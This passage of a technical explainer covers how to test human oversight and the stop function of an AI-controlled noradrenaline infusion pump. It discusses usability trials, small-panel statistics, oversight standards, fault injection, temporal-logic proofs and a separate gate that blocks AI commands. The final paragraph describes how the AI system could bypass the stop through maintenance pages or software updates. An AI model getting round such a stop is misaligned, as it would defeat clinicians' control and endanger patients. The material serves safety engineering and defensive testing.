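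The interview follows both scenarios. FDA recommends neutral, open questions, first about the device in general and then about each error or close call. "What happened after the ventilator alarm?" is a better question than "Why didn't you check the sensor?", which reveals what the nurse should have done. One nurse may say they never saw the rate change, in which case a louder tone might help. Another may have seen it and thought the patient was getting sicker. A louder tone would only have drawn that nurse's attention to the false reading sooner, but a message that the bed had moved might have led them to check the sensor.

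Some failures come from the test itself. For example, a nurse might ignore the sensor because they assume its position on a mannequin does not matter. The FDA accepts such explanations, but if there are many, the manufacturer may have to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

If nurses fail for other reasons, the manufacturer should change the design and test the changed parts again. If it proposes more training or a clearer manual, it must give FDA data showing that this works. FDA accepts remaining serious errors only if reducing them further is impractical and the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

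### Complacency and the limits of simulation

FDA recommends designing the test scenarios and follow-up questions to capture complacency and automation bias. The infusion test includes 90 uneventful minutes for this purpose. Researchers could compare how often each nurse looks at the monitor in the first and last half hour, and later ask the nurse how often they had expected the system to be wrong.

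A nurse who answers 288 proposals a shift sees thousands in a month, and 18 good changes in a simulator can hardly produce the same trust. Participants also know that someone is watching them. FDA acknowledges that automation-related errors may be unpredictable and that a realistic evaluation may require testing during actual use. It asks manufacturers to consider whether a simulation is enough for each scenario involving automation.

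FDA wants suitable simulated tests before actual-use testing, and a US study on real patients may need the agency's permission. Researchers also can't move a real patient's sensor to see whether the nurse notices, but they can record how long nurses look at a proposal before approving it and whether they re-level the sensor after moving a bed. For clinical trials, the closed-loop guidance recommends that manufacturers collect data on how users respond to faults and fallback modes. But users in trials usually receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary staff, so they may respond better.

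Training can also distort the test results. FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency and automation failures in practice sessions. This probably prepares them well for the ward, but a nurse who practised with a misplaced sensor last week will look for one in the test. The manufacturer should therefore test with a different fault from the one it used in training, and every hospital that buys the device should receive the same training.

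### What 15 users can show

If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A usability test with 15 participants has about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of revealing a problem that affects 10 per cent of users. For a problem that affects 1 per cent of users, the chance is only 14 per cent.

Suppose instead that all 15 nurses succeed. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18 per cent, or nearly one nurse in five, because (1 − 0.18)¹⁵ ≈ 0.05.

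| Participants, all successful | Chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of users | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 5% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 1% |

For a veto to work 95 per cent of the time, each of its five links must work about 99 per cent of the time. Showing this for a single link takes 299 attempts with no failures, or 473 with one. At two hours a session, 299 nurses would need about 600 hours in the simulator. Even a device with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would fail at least once in about a quarter of 299-attempt tests.

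Having 15 nurses repeat the task 20 times each would produce 300 results but would not solve the problem, because after the first misplaced sensor the nurses would all check for another. Also, if one nurse in ten never checks the sensor, there is a 21 per cent chance that a panel of 15 includes no such nurse, however often its members repeat the task.

FDA bases its minimum of 15 test participants partly on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Random groups of 15 found at least 90 per cent of the known problems, and 97 per cent on average. These figures are less reassuring for rare errors, because a problem that affects one user in 100 has only a 45 per cent chance of appearing among 60 people, and if it never appeared it would not count among the known problems.

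FDA answers this arithmetic by describing validation tests as mainly qualitative. Manufacturers use them to find and improve the part of the interface that causes an error, without estimating how often the error occurs or setting a numerical pass mark. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line that is still connected to the patient, and two others say that the same screen confused them. These results are enough for the manufacturer to know that it should redesign the screen, even without a precise error rate.

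This is a good answer for buttons, labels and alarms. It is less convincing when a manufacturer relies on nurses' vigilance, because some nurses may not look at the sensor even if there is no faulty part to fix. Relying on them is then adequate only if enough of them look, and the closed-loop guidance does not specify how many is enough. A manufacturer that wants to claim a specific rate needs larger simulations or evidence from actual use. If it can't get that evidence, it should add a protective measure that doesn't depend on the nurse noticing anything.

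### When FDA sees the results

Manufacturers do not always have to send FDA their test results. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for manufacturers, describes three categories of submission that apply from 1 August 2026. In the first, a change does not affect how people use the device, and FDA asks only for a conclusion and a short summary. In the second, the manufacturer explains why no new test results are necessary. The third requires a full report that includes the validation test.

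A new noradrenaline system would almost certainly need the full report. It has several critical tasks and a complicated interface, and humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* notes that FDA's new guidance names infusion pumps as a device type with known use errors.

A later update might require a much smaller submission. FDA's example of the lightest category is an improved algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, with no change to the interface. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could retrain the noradrenaline model, keep the same interface and submit only a summary. But if the new model's errors are rarer and more plausible, nurses may find them harder to catch. FDA stresses that the category determines what manufacturers submit, and that they must still decide when to test. Manufacturers should repeat the lowered-bed scenario after any update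 that could change the system's errors.

### Standards for human oversight

The existing usability standard was not written for AI. A planned third part of *Medical Devices*, IEC TS 62366-3, would give guidance on applying that standard to devices that use AI and machine learning. Its schedule listed a committee draft, an early stage, for 25 September 2026.

Two other drafts deal with human oversight of AI in any field. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42105, extends TS 8200, the specification on whether a machine can be controlled. It would add guidance on how people control and monitor an AI system throughout its life. It applies to organisations of every type, so a manufacturer could use it to design the controls and a hospital could use it to plan who watches the infusion at night. A 12-week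 ballot on the draft began in November 2025, and the public comment period in Germany ended on 16 February 2026. Because it is guidance, it would not require anyone to test whether their overseers succeed.

The European draft standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, contains requirements. In February, VDE described the planned oversight standard as EN 18229-1, but part 1 now covers logging. The British standards body, BSI, published the public draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July 2026, and its German counterpart, DIN, took comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for the standard, say it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

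Its main addition would be legal. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard of this kind, regulators presume that a product made to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. That could give the noradrenaline system's manufacturer a more definite way to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which is loosely worded.

EN 18229-3 is not specific to any sector, so a manufacturer that followed it would still have to work out how a stop would affect a particular patient.

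## Testing the stop function with faults and formal models

Even when a nurse presses the right button in time, the machine still has to respond. Engineers can test that response without nurses. They can also set a stricter standard for it, because a pump can repeat a test thousands of times without fatigue or practice affecting the results.

### Requirements that a pump can fail

The requirement "The pump shall stop promptly" can't be tested until "promptly" is defined. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) judged 23 of 97 safety requirements for a generic opioid pump too vague to prove or test. One was that flow interruptions at low rates "should be minimal".

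The stop function of an opioid pump needs at least three measurable requirements:

1. Delivery ceases within two seconds of a stop request.
2. Once stopped, the pump delivers nothing until an authorised person restarts it.
3. The screen never shows "stopped" while the drug is flowing.

The two seconds are counted from the button press, so they include any network delay. For noradrenaline, the same requirements apply to automatic control instead of delivery, because the drug has to keep flowing.

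A pump that never delivers any drug meets all three requirements, so the manufacturer has to test the stop function together with ordinary delivery and check that an authorised restart works.

The ISO/IEC controllability specification has separate clauses on functional and non-functional testing. In software engineering, functional tests cover what a system does, and non-functional tests cover how well it does it, such as how fast or under what load. A stop that takes 1.5 seconds with one pump on the network but six seconds with twenty would pass a functional test and fail a non-functional one.

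ISO/IEC also describe systems that return to their original state if they fail to reach a new one. After a failed stop, such a system would return to automatic control. The noradrenaline system should instead stay in "stopping" with its alarm sounding, and testers should check this by making a stop fail.

### Bench tests and simulated patients

In a bench test, the pump runs on a table with no patient attached. A mechanical finger presses stop, and instruments outside the pump record when the motor and the flow change. The pump's own log isn't enough, because one software fault could both delay the stop and make the log record the wrong time.

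Counting drops is too slow for this, because at 6 millilitres an hour a pump delivers about a fifteenth of a drop in two seconds. Testers can time the motor electronically and weigh the output on a laboratory balance to check that the flow matches. A pump can be accurate over an hour and still deliver in pulses many seconds apart. The FDA recommends demonstrating a pump's accuracy over periods no longer than the interval between the controller's updates.

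A pump that stops in 1.2 seconds on average may still be unsafe if one stop in 500 takes a minute. If the pump stops in time in 2,995 consecutive trials, its failure rate under those conditions is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At 30 seconds each, these trials take about 25 hours, whereas showing a failure rate below 1 per cent for nurses took 600 hours in the simulator. But trials with a full battery and a quiet network don't show whether the pump will stop in time with a flat battery or a busy network. FDA recommends stress-testing the finished device in the worst realistic conditions of clinical use.

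In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real device treats a simulated patient. An instrument measures what the pump delivers and sends the measurement to a computer model, which calculates the patient's blood pressure. A signal generator then mimics the output of a pressure sensor, and the controller responds as it would on a ward. For example, testers could stop automatic control two minutes after a rate increase and see how far the pressure rises while the pump holds its rate.

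The test equipment adds delays of its own, which FDA asks manufacturers to measure and allow for. Suppose the equipment records a stop after 2.9 seconds, and its own delay varies between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The pump took between 1.4 and 2.4 seconds to stop, so the result is inconclusive.

FDA generally expects manufacturers to test a controller on a different patient model from the one they used to design it, and to compare the test model with data not used to build it. If the controller and the simulated patient both assume that noradrenaline acts within two minutes, the test won't show how the controller performs when the drug takes longer.

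A computer can simulate the pump and the sensor as well. Such tests are fast enough to cover thousands of simulated patients and faults, but a simulated pump includes only the defects its programmer thought of. Researchers therefore combine methods. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* reports on a controller tested in computer, benchtop and animal models. The researchers consider their approach technically feasible, but say it needs more experiments and engineering safeguards before it would be safe to use on patients.

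### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds. According to Felippe and colleagues, a closed loop for this kind of drug depends on acknowledged messages, consistent units, synchronised clocks and safe behaviour when a component is unavailable. Testers can break each of these in turn, for instance by setting the pump's clock ten minutes behind the workstation's.

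Testers of the noradrenaline system could place a computer between the workstation and the pump to delay, copy or delete messages. In the tests below, the current rate is 6 millilitres an hour unless stated otherwise.

| Action | Injected fault | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse presses stop during a change from 6 to 8 | Stop arrives while the motor is speeding up | Automatic control is off within two seconds, and the pump holds either 6 or 8 and shows which |
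| Doctor presses stop at the workstation | The pump's acknowledgement is lost | Workstation shows "Stopping", sounds an alarm after five seconds, and can safely send the stop again |
| Nobody touches the stopped system | Pump loses all power for 20 seconds | Pump resumes the held rate with automatic control off, sounds an alarm and still shows the reason for the stop |
| Nurse stops automatic control | An old command, "set the rate to 8", arrives late and then twice more | Pump discards and logs all three copies |
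| Doctor presses stop as the nurse presses start at the bedside | Commands arrive almost together, in each order | Automatic control ends up off either way, and the nurse can see why |
| Nurse restarts automatic control | Workstation screen freezes on "Automatic control off" | A separate circuit blanks the screen within five seconds |
| Nurse refuses any increase above 6 | AI system proposes 8, then 7.9, then 6.5 | No increase reaches the pump while the refusal is in force, but decreases and alarms still work |

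In the first test, the pump must not settle at 7 while the screens show 6 or 8. ISO/IEC define an atomic operation as one that a system is guaranteed to either perform or not perform. A rate change should be atomic in this sense.

Writing a pass criterion can reveal a decision that nobody has made. Automatic control should clearly stay off after a power cut, but someone also has to decide whether the pump should resume the drug. After a 20-second cut, the pump should resume noradrenaline at the held rate, because leaving it off until a nurse arrives could be fatal. After a 20-minute cut, the patient may have received the drug from another pump, and resuming could double the dose.

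The word "never" in the third requirement is too strict, because a frozen screen can be wrong for up to five seconds before the circuit blanks it. The manufacturer should state that limit in the requirement.

Faults can also coincide. Seven faults make 21 pairs, and if each fault can occur at any of 100 moments, there are 210,000 combinations to test. At 30 seconds per test, running them all would take about 73 days.

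### Two requirements in temporal logic

Model checking can cover such combinations much faster because it works on a model of the system instead of the system itself. The model is a state machine, like the one for the latched stop, and can include clocks for time limits. A program then checks whether each state the model can reach breaks a requirement.

Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The first requirement for an opioid pump is

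G (stop → F≤2 ¬delivering).

G means "at every moment", F≤2 means "at some moment within the next two seconds", and ¬ means "not". The whole formula means that whenever there is a stop request, delivery is off at some moment within the next two seconds.

A pump that paused for a tenth of a second and then carried on would satisfy this formula. The second requirement rules that out:

G (stopped → (¬delivering W restart)).

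Here "restart" means an authorised restart, and W means "weak until". Once the pump has stopped, it delivers nothing until a restart happens, and if none happens, it never delivers again.

The simpler formula G (stopped → ¬delivering) is much weaker than the version with W. If a power cut erases the pump's record of the stop, "stopped" becomes false and the simpler formula allows delivery. The version with W still forbids delivery, because the pump was stopped earlier and nobody has authorised a restart.

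For noradrenaline, "automatic control" replaces "delivering" in both formulas. This sequence violates the second one:

1. At 02:02:00, the nurse presses stop.
2. Less than a second later, the pump switches automatic control off and shows that it has done so.
3. The power fails just before the pump saves the stop to permanent memory.
4. At 02:02:20, the power returns. The pump reads its last saved record, which is "running".
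5. At 02:02:25, the AI system sends "set the rate to 8" and the pump obeys.

Automatic control switched off in time, which meets the first requirement, but it switched back on without authorisation, which violates the second. A rule that treats a missing or damaged record as a stop would not help, because this record is intact but out of date.

A bench test could easily miss the fault. Suppose the pump takes 50 milliseconds to save the stop, and testers cut the power at a random moment in the ten seconds after each stop. Each trial has a one in 200 chance of cutting the power during the save, so 100 trials have a 39 per cent chance of finding the fault. A model checker finds it by trying a power failure after every step, and reports the sequence of steps as a counterexample. This works only if the engineers included power failures in the model and treated displaying the stop and saving it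 as separate steps.

Saving the stop before displaying it would prevent this sequence, but the power could still fail between the button press and the save. Having the pump always start up with automatic control off would be safer.

### What researchers have proved about opioid pumps

Much of the published work concerns patient-controlled opioid pumps. Researchers at the FDA started a project to produce generic pump models and safety requirements that manufacturers could check their software against. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) presents the project's model of an opioid pump.

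Kim and colleagues translated a later version into the language of the model checker UPPAAL. Their model had more than 50 states and 100 transitions, and covered the start-up tests, drug check, dose programming and infusion. It left out the component that detects alarm conditions. They let the pump's modelled surroundings send any input at any time, so the proofs would hold whatever buttons people pressed.

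They wrote 20 of the 97 requirements in temporal logic and proved all 20 after adding time limits that the original model lacked. One of these requirements is that the pump cannot give an extra dose during its start-up tests.

| Type of requirement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in the model | 20 | Alert if someone leaves the pump paused too long |
| Suitable for proof, but the model lacks the detail | 23 | After a fault, stop immediately without finishing the pump stroke |
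| Testable only on the finished pump | 31 | Put the date and time on every log entry |
| Too vague | 23 | Keep interruptions at low flow "minimal" |

The second row contains the requirement to stop immediately after a fault, which is closest to the first formula. The model did not include pump strokes, so the team could not check whether the pump would stop mid-stroke.

Kim and colleagues then generated software from the model and ran it on a real pump. To test the alert for a long pause, they first had to get the pump into its paused state. They describe finding the necessary steps by using the model checker to try to prove that the pump can never reach that state. The checker produces a counterexample, which lists the steps to follow. When the team left the pump paused for longer than the limit, it raised the alert.

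*Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems*, by Arney, Pajic, Lee and colleagues, reports a formal analysis of an interlock that stops an opioid pump when the patient's oxygen falls. A simple controller from earlier research did not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures, but a more complex one did. Mangharam and Pappas give a lost stop command as an example of such a failure, and the time-limited tickets described earlier as the solution.

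The team used a detailed patient simulation to estimate how quickly oxygen could fall, then put those times into a simpler UPPAAL model. In that model, they verified that the patient could not reach a critical oxygen level and that the pump would stop if the patient reached a less severe "alarming" level. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* also reports that such a system needs a reliable network with tight limits on message delays.

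Screens and buttons can go through the same process. Researchers have specified a user interface for the generic pump in a form that a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) could compare with FDA's safety requirements. A manufacturer could use this method to prove that the software never displays "stopped" while the pump reports a flow, but not to prove that the pump's report is accurate.

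UPPAAL is still used in medicine. *A Systematic Review on the Applications of Uppaal* describes projects on classifying abnormal heart rhythms, remote rehabilitation and hospital communications.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a formula, which may be narrower than the requirement it came from. One of the generic pump's requirements forbids extra doses whenever the pump is in an alarm state, but Kim and colleagues' formula for it covers only the unknown-drug alarm. Their formula for the long pause requires an alert but sets no deadline for it.

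A proof about a model also doesn't cover code that someone adds afterwards. Kim and colleagues wrote code by hand to connect the patient's button to the verified software. This code ignored requests for an extra dose when the pump wasn't ready to give one, which is sensible for a dose. But if a manufacturer handled the stop button in the same way, the pump could fail to stop when a nurse pressed the button while a menu was open.

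The interlock's proof depends on how fast patients deteriorate. In the simplest patient model that Mangharam and Pappas describe, blood oxygen falls along an exponential curve towards a minimum m. The time it takes to fall from an alarming level a to a critical level c is

t = (1/α) × ln[(a − m) ÷ (c − m)],

where α measures the speed of the fall. The interlock works if the pump stops within t. In their example, the worst-case delays up to that point add up to 3.8 seconds.

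Suppose the alarming level is 90 per cent, the critical level 85 and the minimum 70. For a patient with an α of 0.07 per second, t is 4.1 seconds, so the pump stops just in time. For a patient with an α of 0.1, t is 2.9 seconds, and the pump stops too late. A proof that assumed no patient had an α above 0.07 would be mathematically correct but would not apply to the second patient.

Wrong sensor readings can undermine a proof in the same way. In the lowered-bed case, the system meets both temporal-logic requirements because nobody has asked it to stop. An arm cuff is a useful independent check, but *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that automatic cuffs also misread, often because the cuff is the wrong size.

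People are even harder to model. Feng and colleagues propose formal proofs as evidence that the interlock's controller calculates tickets correctly and that the pump interprets them correctly. For nurses' behavior, they propose training materials and guidelines, which are much weaker evidence.

### Keeping the stop outside the learned model

Model checking seems impossible for a learned controller, because a program can search only the states that someone has listed. ISO/IEC warn that developers cannot entirely determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist.

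But the stop doesn't have to be part of the learned model. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two systems, one that provides the AI and one that provides the means of control. In the noradrenaline pump, the second system could be a small program, here called a gate, that receives every command from the AI system and discards it while a stop is in force.

Engineers can then prove the second requirement without knowing how the AI system works. They model the system as a source that may send any command at any time, just as Kim and colleagues modelled the pump's surroundings. If the model checker finds no violation, no AI output can undo the stop. The proof remains valid after the manufacturer retrains the AI system, provided the gate and its connections stay the same.

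The gate can limit how far the AI system's doses go wrong, though it doesn't improve them. FDA recommends considering limits on the rate of delivery and on how fast that rate changes. If the gate blocks any rate that differs by more than 1 millilitre an hour from the last one a person approved, engineers can prove that it enforces that limit too.

The gate needs separate hardware as well as separate software to meet the first requirement. If it shares a processor with the AI system, a long calculation could delay the stop beyond two seconds. A bench test should therefore measure the stopping time while the AI system is running at full load.

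The proof also applies only if every automatic command passes through the gate. Some may bypass it if the AI system can log in to the pump's maintenance page or install software updates. Testers can look for such routes by setting the gate to block everything and then trying to change the rate from the AI system's computer. If the rate changes, the AI system can bypass the stop.
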